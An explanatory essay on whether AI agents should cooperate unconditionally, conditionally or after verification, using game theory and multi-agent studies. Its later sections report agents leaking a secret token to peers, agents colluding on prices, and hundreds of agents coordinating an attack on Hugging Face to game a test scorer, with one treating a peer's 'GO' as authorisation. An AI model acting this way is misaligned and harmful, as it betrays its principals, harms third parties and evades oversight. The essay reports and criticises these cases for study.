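# Should AI agents cooperate unconditionally, conditionally, or only after verifying their counterpart?

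## The choice an agent faces when it meets an unknown counterpart

An AI agent is software that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf, usually by using a large language model to plan steps and operate tools. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies now let agents buy, sell, negotiate and work in shared files, and the agent on the other side (the counterpart) often belongs to a stranger. An agent could always cooperate with such a counterpart, cooperate depending on how the counterpart behaves, or cooperate only after verifying it. Game theorists have studied versions of this choice since 1950, and developers now have to make it when they build agents.

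A manufacturer's purchasing agent that needs 200 replacement pumps might negotiate with a supplier's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists this kind of negotiation among the likely uses of agents across companies. Sometimes both firms have agreed to common rules beforehand. In what the Department calls open environments, nobody governs both agents, and the buyer's agent may not know who runs the seller's.

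Suppose the seller's agent offers the pumps at a good price, and the payment and parcel must be sent at the same time. The buyer's agent cooperates by sending a payment that will clear, and defects by sending one that it will cancel once the parcel arrives. The seller's agent cooperates by shipping the pumps as described, and defects by shipping scrap. If only one side defects, it ends up with both the money and the pumps. If both defect, each keeps what it had. Milder cheating has the same structure, such as when a buyer's agent disputes a valid invoice or a seller's agent substitutes a cheaper part without disclosing it.

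### The prisoner's dilemma

The pump deal is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. Each party gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table below shows the usual payoffs, with the buyer's first in each cell.

| | Seller's agent cooperates | Seller's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

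The customary payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to cheat a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the other side defects. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S. The customary payoffs meet that condition because 3 is greater than 2.5, so two agents cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other.

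In a single deal, if the seller ships real pumps, the buyer's agent gets 5 by cancelling the payment and 3 by honouring it. If the seller ships scrap, the agent gets 1 by cancelling and 0 by honouring. Defecting by cancelling yields more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The seller's agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Even if the buyer's agent learned everything about the seller's goals, it would still do better by defecting.

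Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither agent can gain by changing its own move alone. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The outcome in which only one agent defects is not an equilibrium either, because the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

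Any swap of goods that neither side can enforce has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person exchange in which each party values its own item at V and the other's at k times V. The temptation is to keep your own item while receiving the other's, which is worth V + kV. With V = 1 and k = 3, that payoff is 4, compared with 3 if both hand over their items, 1 if both keep them, and 0 for giving yours up and receiving nothing. These are the customary numbers, except that the temptation payoff is usually 5.

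Real buyers can also walk away. The manufacturer has a more expensive supplier that it already knows, so we can let each agent leave the deal for a payoff between P and R, say 2. Leaving is now the best reply to a defector, so defection no longer dominates and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The trade can still fail, because cheating a cooperator yields 5 rather than 3, and if both agents leave, neither can gain by coming back alone.

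Recent language models play one-shot games much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model set-ups from 2024 and 2025 on four one-shot dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. All but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. The average payoff was about 7% of the way from what players get when everyone defects to what they get when everyone cooperates. A purchasing agent usually has a vaguer brief than maximising points and may act differently, but its developer cannot assume it will cooperate by default.

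### Three dispositions

A disposition, in the sense needed here, is a rule that fixes an agent's move for every situation it may meet.

- **Unconditional cooperation:** the agent cooperates whatever the counterpart is or does.
- **Conditional cooperation:** the agent cooperates or not according to the counterpart's observed behaviour.
- **Verified cooperation:** the agent cooperates only after checking evidence, other than the counterpart's past behaviour towards itself, that the counterpart will cooperate or is bound to.

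An agent might verify a counterpart by checking its code, a contract with a penalty clause, or its record with other buyers. An agent can also combine rules, for instance by verifying a new seller and then watching how it behaves.

An agent that cooperates unconditionally pays a stranger on their first deal. An agent that cooperates only after verification asks for evidence first, and defects or leaves if it gets none. A conditional cooperator has no past behaviour to respond to, so its rule must include an opening move. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, opens with cooperation and then copies the counterpart's last move. If a deal consists of one exchange and is never repeated, tit-for-tat therefore acts exactly like an unconditional cooperator, and a cheat takes the same money from both.

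But a single deal can contain many moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that meet an unknown partner for only one game and adjust to the partner's moves within it. A purchasing agent can get the same effect by ordering the pumps in ten instalments, though it still has to risk the first one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. An agent that opens by cooperating may have to take a loss to get that evidence. An agent that verifies first instead spends resources on checks and misses good deals when an honest seller has no proof to offer.

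All three definitions describe what an agent does but not why. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes agents that value another agent's success for its own sake from agents that cooperate because doing so serves their own goals. The two can behave identically for a long time. In the paper's example, an agent cooperates with a copy of itself. When the copy's rewards conflict with its own, an agent that cares about the group should keep cooperating, while one that cooperates only because copies share its goals should stop.

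### Cooperating, obeying, trusting and being honest

"Cooperative" can mean several things that a developer needs to keep apart. Confusing cooperation with obedience is the most dangerous mistake. An agent owes obedience to its principal and to anyone else with authority over it, but not to its counterpart. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives an example. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that instructions can come from the company itself, developers and users, and that a "chain of command" determines which of them apply. The October 2026 revision, published in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications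 within them, and users direct the model's work.

A seller's agent has no authority over the buyer's agent. If it writes "raise the order to 500 units", the buyer's agent has learned only what the seller would like. Cooperating with a cheat limits an agent's loss to the sucker's payoff for that deal, but obeying a cheat sets no such limit, because the cheat then chooses the agent's moves in other matters too.

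An agent can cooperate with a counterpart without trusting its statements. The purchasing agent can pay in full even if it doesn't believe the claim that another buyer is waiting. If a third party holds the payment until the pumps pass inspection, the agent can complete the deal without believing anything the seller's agent writes.

Honesty concerns the agent's own statements. OpenAI's scheme treats it as a separate value, which Newsroom America summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent can honestly decline to cooperate by saying openly that it will send no money before it has the goods. It can also cooperate dishonestly, for example by inventing a rival quote to lower the price and then paying the agreed amount in full. A developer who wants agents to refuse to cooperate with cheats therefore doesn't need agents that lie to them.

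### Exploitability and the incentive to exploit

Two quantities matter when an agent might meet the wrong counterpart. Exploitability is how far the worst counterpart can push the agent's payoff below what mutual defection would give it, and it measures the danger to the agent's principal. The incentive to exploit is how much more a counterpart gains by defecting against the agent than by cooperating with it, and it measures how strongly the agent's disposition encourages others to defect.

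An agent that always cooperates does worst in a single game against a defector. The agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so its exploitability is P − S = 1. The defector gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so the incentive to exploit is T − R = 2.

An agent that always defects never gets less than 1, so its exploitability is 0. A counterpart that faces it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the incentive to exploit is 1, though "exploit" is a slightly awkward word for a counterpart that is only protecting itself. Constant defection protects the agent but gives nobody a reason to cooperate with it.

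Lerer and Peysakhovich measured close variants of both quantities in two longer games. In Coins, two players move around a small board and score one point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In the other game, a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two. The figures below reverse the signs of their measures, with a constant defector as the worst counterpart.

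| Agent | One-round dilemma: exploitability / incentive | Coins: exploitability / incentive | Pong: exploitability / incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 / 2 | 58 / 41 | 18 / 14 |
| Always defects | 0 / 1 | 0 / 58 | 0 / 19 |

The number 58 appears twice in Coins because the amount a cooperator loses by meeting a defector is also the amount a defector's counterpart saves by defecting in return. Neither always cooperating nor always defecting gives a partner any reason to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed an agent that does, by punishing harmful deviations and then returning to cooperation. Its exploitability in Coins was 16, and a partner that cheated it throughout ended up 33 points worse off than one that cooperated.

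The two quantities can change independently, so a remedy can reduce one without reducing the other. Insurance that pays a cheated buyer 1 point raises S from 0 to 1 and reduces the cooperator's exploitability to zero, but the cheat gains as much as before. A fine of 3 points on anyone who cheats a cooperator cuts T from 5 to 2 and removes the incentive to cheat, but a buyer still loses if a reckless seller cheats anyway. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats P − S (risk) and T − R (temptation) as separate parameters that each range from 0 to 1, on a scale where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. On that scale, the customary payoffs have a risk of 0.5 and the maximum temptation of 1. Cheating is therefore very attractive and being cheated is only moderately painful, so results from these payoffs may not apply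 to deals where one bad order ruins the buyer.

### What the agent may not know

Of the three policies, unconditional cooperation is the most vulnerable when an agent doesn't know its counterpart's goals. A seller may want to keep a customer for ten years or may plan to disappear within a week, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally will pay even if it learns which is true.

Conditional cooperation suffers most when an agent does not know how competent its counterpart is. If pumps arrive late, the counterpart may be cheating or may have a muddled inventory system, and an agent that responds to behaviour has to decide which. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent that switched to permanent defection as soon as its partner departed from the expected cooperative move. In the game Coins, two such agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two constant defectors, because each mistook harmless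 variations for cheating. Two agents that instead judged a partner's move by how much the partner gained from it averaged 63.

Doubt about identity weakens verified cooperation the most, because a check is useful only if the verifier knows which agent it covers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many and has its invented identities vouch for each other to build a good reputation. Perrault and Wilder note that even without fraud, agents can be copied, branched and fine-tuned, so it is often unclear what counts as the same agent. Evidence about the model a seller ran on Monday may be of little use if the model is fine-tuned on Tuesday. Doubt about identity also weakens conditional cooperation, because an agent that cheats can return under a new name with a clean history.

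The last thing an agent may not know is whether it will meet the counterpart again. This matters most for conditional cooperation, which can punish a counterpart only by treating it worse in later dealings. If they never meet again, the agent has no future cooperation to withhold. Perrault and Wilder add a complication specific to software. An agent may give no weight to the reputation of its own future continuations, so the prospect of another meeting may not restrain it.

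### Why a developer's choice differs from a person's

A person who trusts strangers risks only their own deals and can reconsider after a bad one, but a developer decides for every copy of a model at once, and the copies serve different principals who may never hear of each other's losses. If the purchasing agent always pays, a seller that discovers this can exploit every copy. Over 10,000 single deals, the seller gains 20,000 points more by cheating than by trading honestly, and the principals finish 10,000 points below mutual defection. An adversary can easily find such a weakness by sending a thousand variants of the same offer to copies of the agent and keeping whichever works. New wording may be enough, since Perrault and Wilder found that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models behave. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a similar kind of probing in the laboratory by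 having a selfish learning agent play Coins repeatedly against a partner whose rule never changed. The agent learned to take everything from a constant cooperator, but it learned to cooperate with a partner that punished costly deviations, and both sides earned more.

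## What unconditional cooperation gains and what it costs

Unconditional cooperation can be exploited, as when the learning agent in Coins took everything from a constant cooperator. But an agent that always cooperates never starts a feud and doesn't have to check its counterparts, and it may suit a principal that owns the agents on both sides. Whether a developer should ever want such an agent depends on how widely these advantages apply.

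### The case for always cooperating

An agent that punishes cheating will sometimes punish an accident. If a shipment of pumps arrives late and the buyer's agent withholds the next payment, an honest seller's agent may hold back the next shipment, and both firms lose business they wanted to keep. An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, so it never starts such a feud. Current models misread each other easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that were given conflicting orders for a shared codebase and quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose.

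Forgiveness helps only if the mishaps really are accidents. A seller's agent could ship scrap in one deal out of five and blame the courier each time. Against a buyer that always pays, the seller's average rises from 3 points to 3.4 and the buyer's falls from 3 to 2.4. Nothing in the buyer's behaviour discourages the seller from shipping scrap every time. Agents can also stop feuds with smaller losses, for example by using Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule of judging a partner's move by what the partner gained from it.

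The saving on checks is easier to calculate. Suppose that a share q of sellers is honest, that walking away is worth 2 points as before, and that a perfect check costs c. An agent that always pays averages 3q. An agent that checks first earns 3 from honest sellers, walks away from the others for 2 and spends c every time, so it averages 2 + q − c. Checking beats always paying only if c is less than 2(1 − q). That limit is 0.1 points when 95% of sellers are honest and 0.8 points when 60% are. In the second case, a buyer that cannot check should walk away from every stranger, because always paying averages only 1.8 points.

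This calculation's weak point is that q depends on the buyer. A seller earns 5 instead of 3 by cheating an agent that never checks, so dishonest sellers will look for such agents, and the share of honest sellers those agents meet will fall. Unconditional cooperators face the same problem in evolving populations. Skipping the check makes sense where something else keeps sellers honest, such as a marketplace that holds the payment until delivery, or where the sums are too small to attract cheats.

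Unconditional cooperation fits best where two agents share a principal. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders the pumps from an agent in the manufacturer's own warehouse, the company cares about the sum of the two payoffs, which is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that cooperates adds 1 point to the sum if the other cooperates and 3 points if the other defects, so the company should want each agent to cooperate whatever the other does.

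To measure what a group with a common task can achieve, Anthropic's researchers told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million.

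The group found flaws at about three times the rate of the solitary agents, but this overstates the group's advantage. Roughly half of its flaws lay outside the directories that the solitary agents were told to search, and inside those directories Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. The clearer benefit was variety, as the agents in the group specialised, built their own tools and chose where to look, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results.

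Bug-hunting is a forgiving task, since an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's work. Even so, the arbiter had to be willing to be uncooperative, because it would have been useless if it had approved every finding to be agreeable. The same is true of an auditor or a code reviewer. Having the same owner also does not ensure that a peer is doing what the owner asked. For example, every agent that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was working for OpenAI.

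### Peers that lie and peers that know better

When agents work together, cooperating often means acting on information from a peer. Anthropic tested how well its Claude models cope when some of that information is false. In each episode, a listener agent made ten to fifteen scored decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the listener that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

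Suppose traffic on one road moves at 60 km/h and on another at 50. Two honest scouts report 60 for the faster road and a liar reports 20. A listener that averages all three gets 47 and takes the slower road. A listener that notices the contradiction can ignore the liar from then on. Anthropic used both policies as baselines, called "trust everyone" and "learn who lies". The second dropped the liar's reports once they had contradicted two other scouts.

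Accuracy on the routing task fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 held at about 0.85, while the Sonnet models, a cheaper line, dropped to 0.62. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between naive trust and perfect detection, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios. The liar was an easy opponent, however. A strategic liar could tell the truth until the most valuable decision and lie only then, leaving the listener no earlier contradiction to learn from. On the other hand, these listeners were not warned that their sources might be unreliable, and a developer can give a deployed agent that warning.

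A lie that fools one copy of a model will probably fool others, because copies tend to act alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their shared code the same name.

Trusting less can also do damage, as Anthropic's second test of trust, a "hidden profile" task, shows. Groups of four agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, then voted for one. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held facts that should have led the group to choose the other. For instance, everyone might know that one candidate has the better degree, while only one agent knows that she made up her last job.

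Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85% of episodes, while the other models did so in 17% to 36%, with 400 episodes per model. Deciding by a single coin toss would have given 50%. The task was not hard, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Too little trust explains only part of the failure. In some groups, the agent with the decisive fact may never mention it, or may mention it but give way once the others agree on the worse option. Such an agent is too agreeable, and training it to go along with its peers would make the problem worse.

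Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust solves both problems, since more scepticism helps against the lying scout and hurts in the hidden-profile task. But an agent could handle both by discounting contradicted reports and taking new ones seriously, because the liar contradicts other witnesses, while the agent with the decisive fact adds something nobody else knows. Mythos 5 did fairly well at both tasks. This policy fails when a liar invents a fact that no other agent can contradict. Comparing reports is then useless, and the group needs outside evidence, such as a call to the candidate's former employer.

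### Secrets in exchange for help

A counterpart can exploit an agent without lying, by offering help in exchange for something the agent has no right to give. Researchers at AE Studio tested this with nine coding agents, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов*. The agents had to repair a faulty pricing service and keep an access token secret. They could get a solution from a forum with 24 other bots, but the bots first required them to hand over the token and run an installation script they had no reason to trust.

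The researchers had stated plainly that the token was confidential. In 181 runs with this forum, agents gave it away in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary help forums, which set no such conditions, the figures were 2% and 0%. Agents under pressure to finish the task also ran the script more often. Of those told that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% of agents without that threat. Few of the agents that gave away the token told their user without being asked.

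The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-6.1-Sol kept the token in all 50 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper models, accounted for a large share of the leaks. The 15% therefore depends on the mix of models tested and is not an estimate for any particular agent. The result for GPT-6.1-Sol matters more for the argument because it shows that an agent can keep a secret even with access to a forum full of persuasive strangers.

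The leaking agents gave away something that belonged to their principal in exchange for help with their own task. A stolen token may also open systems unrelated to that task. Longer contact with other agents seems to increase the danger. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations when they tested agents in conversations of several turns rather than one.

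### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

The prisoner's dilemma includes only the payoffs of its two players, but in many real dilemmas, cooperation between agents harms their principals or third parties. This is called collusion, and the standard example is price-fixing.

Suppose three sellers buy pumps at 10 each, and 90 customers will each buy one pump for up to 15. If all three sellers charge 15 and share the customers equally, each earns 150. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins all 90 customers and earns 360. Its rivals then cut their prices too, and competition pushes the price towards 10 and profits towards zero. Among the sellers, keeping the price at 15 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. The 450 they earn together by cooperating comes entirely from the customers, who get a fair price only if the sellers defect.

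Anthropic ran a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price, with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

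The agreements made over the private channel are clearly collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because strong competition also drives sellers of identical goods to a single price, just above cost. A shared price well above cost that nobody undercuts is the sign of collusion. Anthropic does count the matching as collusion and connects it with the agents' similarity, because sellers that all reason the same way can stop competing without any agreement.

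No one had trained or told these agents to cooperate unconditionally, and such training could make a cartel more durable. Cartels tend to break up because each member can gain by cheating the others. In the example, a cheater earns 360 instead of 150. A member that always cooperates with its fellow sellers never cheats. It would keep its price at 15 even after a rival had taken all its customers, which would also harm its own principal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions that Claude also formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest called Vending-Bench Arena.

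### Agents that joined an attack

The most serious known case of agents cooperating against the interests of others took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone, and many had impossible tasks. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software. Over several days, agents used these messages to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

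METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They worked together well, sharing discoveries, dividing up the work and achieving things that none could have achieved alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents joined experiments that put their own task at risk so that the group could learn from the result, although a number of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

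The agents cooperated successfully, but they seriously harmed almost everyone else involved. Hugging Face lost control of credentials and some private data. OpenAI, the principal of all the agents, had to delay its largest training runs. The agents themselves gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

The agents gave far too much weight to requests from peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it had no authority to do so, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A peer has no more authority over an agent than a seller has over a buyer, so the message should not have changed the agent's decision to pause. Anderson points to a related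 habit in the agents' recorded reasoning, where one agent justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it".

Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that judged the activity on the board "clearly unethical." Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but worried that this might be social engineering, and a peer rejected the idea. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. All these agents could read the same board, so contact with misbehaving peers does not always lead an agent to join in.

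It is hard to say how much of the attack was due to excessive cooperation. Of the tens of thousands of agents tested, only about 1,200 used the main board. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so peers may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without them. The impossible tasks also contributed. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents also lacked the instructions that OpenAI's products normally include. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT set-up made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of its analysis, so its counts are approximate.

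OpenAI trains its models to divide a task among subagents, which communicate through an official tool, and this training rewards collaboration. The company believes the agents sought each other out because the habit of collaborating spread to situations where it had given them no such tool. Its review of training records partly supports this. In rare cases, agents had improvised their own channels during training, and the training had reinforced the behaviour. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common during one training run.

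According to Anderson, OpenAI also hypothesizes that training models to serve as subagents under an orchestrating agent taught them to defer to other agents. This is plausible because a good subagent accepts goals from another agent without asking where they came from. But the training records are about communication, and an agent can communicate with its peers without obeying them. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models with and without subagent training. Anderson adds that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. He says it would help to know whether Anthropic trains its models similarly. He would find the behaviour less worrying as a side effect of subagent training than as a general strategy that models discover whenever it helps them succeed.

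Bad behaviour can also spread through a group without any hacking. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread to others. Some agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. An agent that cooperates with everyone cannot choose between the cheaters and the agents opposing them.

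### What acceptable cooperation must exclude

Forbidding agents to work together would prevent both the price-fixing and the attack, but it would also give up gains like those of the bug-hunting group. According to OpenAI's technical report, communication between agents is not a problem in itself. A developer therefore needs to distinguish the cooperation agents may engage in from the cooperation they must refuse.

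One limit on cooperation is that an agent should give a counterpart only what its principal has authorised, and a counterpart's request can't extend that authority. The agent therefore shouldn't trade a secret token for help or treat a peer's "GO" as permission. It can still be generous in many ways. If the manufacturer agrees, the purchasing agent may pay a new seller in advance, overlook a late parcel or share its delivery schedule.

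The principal's approval is not enough, however, because the owners of three colluding sellers might be delighted with the result. An agent should also refuse to join others in doing anything its principal would have no right to do itself. A company may not fix prices with its competitors or break into another company's servers, so its agents may not do either on its behalf. Some cases remain difficult. A shop may usually match a rival's published price, but if every shop does the same, customers can end up paying cartel prices. A single agent may be unable to tell that this is happening, so someone who can see the whole market, such as a regulator or the marketplace's operator, has to look for it.

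Agents that cooperate conditionally, or only after verifying their counterpart, need the same limits as unconditional cooperators. Sellers that respond to each other's behaviour can sustain a cartel by punishing any member that lowers its price, and sellers that can inspect each other's pricing software can join a cartel at less risk. Both approaches protect an agent from its counterpart, but they don't protect third parties, such as customers who pay the cartel's price or a company whose servers the agents attack.

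## How conditional cooperation works in repeated games

If the manufacturer will need more pumps next month, its purchasing agent can make the next payment depend on what arrived this time. A seller that ships scrap would then lose later business, which may be worth more than what it gains by cheating. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the counterpart's last move.

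### How future rounds make cooperation pay

Suppose that after each order, another follows with probability w, called the continuation probability. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out how large w must be so that nobody can gain by cheating a tit-for-tat player.

Take a seller that faces such a buyer and considers shipping scrap every time. With the customary payoffs it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, while an honest seller earns 3 throughout. The cheat gains T − R = 2 points once and loses R − P = 2 points in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w/(1 − w). Permanent defection therefore fails to pay if

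(R − P) × w/(1 − w) ≥ T − R, or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

A subtler seller alternates between scrap and good pumps. It gains 2 points in the first round. In the second it ships good pumps while the buyer's agent retaliates, so it gets 0 instead of 3. The buyer's agent then cooperates again and the seller can repeat the trick. Each cycle gains T − R and, with probability w, costs R − S. Alternation fails to pay if

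w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, so it has only two states, about to cooperate or about to defect. Axelrod showed that the best reply to it must therefore repeat a pattern of at most two moves, so more elaborate schemes don't need to be checked. If w is at least 2/3, which means three or more rounds on average, tit-for-tat deters every kind of cheating. The table gives a seller's expected total against a tit-for-tat buyer.

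| Seller's policy | w = 0.9 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Always defects | 14 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 26.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat deters a seller who always defects but not one who alternates between defecting and cooperating. A harsher rule, permanent retaliation (also called grim trigger), would deter both. An agent following it cooperates until the other side first defects, and then defects forever. An alternating seller can exploit that agent only once, so a w of 1/2 is enough to deter both sellers. No rule that opens with cooperation can deter permanent defection at a lower w, because a permanent defector is guaranteed 5 points in the first round and at least 1 in each round after it.

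The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If cheating a cooperator earned 5.7 points instead of 5, the second threshold would rise from 2/3 to 0.9. At 6 points it would reach 1, and tit-for-tat could no longer deter alternation, no matter how long the relationship was likely to last.

Axelrod describes a large maker of packaging materials that inspected its records and found no legally binding contract for two-thirds of its orders. Each side had relied on the other's wish to do business again. But he also notes that when a manufacturer is about to fail, even its best customers start to refuse payment and complain of defects or late delivery. A purchasing agent should likewise expect a seller that is about to close to behave differently, whatever its record.

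### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose both agents know that the contract covers exactly ten instalments. In the tenth round, neither has future business to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states the general result that mutual defection is the only equilibrium for any known number of rounds.

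The argument assumes that each agent expects the other to follow it to the end, but players often don't. In a 1950 trial of the game at the RAND Corporation, an economist and a mathematician played 100 rounds and often cooperated. Against a seller that plays tit-for-tat, a buyer's agent does best to cheat only in the tenth round, which earns it 32 points instead of 30. Cooperation starts to unravel when the seller anticipates this and cheats in the ninth. A developer can prevent this by leaving the number of instalments open, or by having a third party hold the last payment until the goods arrive.

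### Ten rounds among cooperators and cheats

The thresholds show when a tit-for-tat player can keep a self-interested counterpart cooperating, but not whether tit-for-tat is worth playing when some counterparts will defect regardless. Suppose an agent plays 10-round matches against strangers, of whom a share q play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Neither type treats the last round differently, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the last round backward.

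| Agent's rule | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat averages 30q + 9(1 − q), or 9 + 21q. Permanent defection averages 14q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 4q. Tit-for-tat therefore scores higher when q exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. An agent that always cooperates averages 30q, which is higher than the average for permanent defection only when q exceeds 10/26, or about 38%.

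Tit-for-tat risks 1 point to gain 16 by opening with cooperation. The unconditional cooperator risks 10 points for the same gain, because it keeps cooperating with a defector for all ten rounds. These potential losses over the whole match are the two strategies' exploitability, as defined earlier.

Longer matches widen the difference. With n rounds, tit-for-tat needs q to exceed 1/(2n − 3), which is a third for three rounds and about half a percent for 100. The unconditional cooperator needs q to exceed n/(3n − 4), which never falls below a third because its losses to cheats grow as fast as its gains from cooperators. Axelrod found the same 1/17 threshold for tit-for-tat in matches of uncertain length that last ten rounds on average (w = 0.9).

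### Axelrod's tournaments

Real counterparts follow many more rules than these. To find out what works against a variety of strategies, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated dilemma with the usual payoffs. He added a program that moved at random to the fourteen entries. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for exactly 200 rounds, and he ran the whole tournament five times. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each program 600 points a match, and constant mutual defection 200.

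Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program in Axelrod's tournament and won with an average of 504 points. Eight entries were "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. These eight took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504 points, and the best of the other entries averaged 401.

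An entry called Joss shows how the others lost points. It played tit-for-tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time when its counterpart had just cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection, in round 6, set off a series of alternating retaliations. Another, in round 25, led both programs to defect for the rest of the match. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each program would have earned 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

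Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament. It drew 62 entries from six countries, and each match had a 0.346% chance of ending after any round, so entrants could not design a program around a known last round. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again, with 434.7 points, compared with 453 for full cooperation. The runner-up was less than a point behind. Of the top 15 programs, 14 were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom 15.

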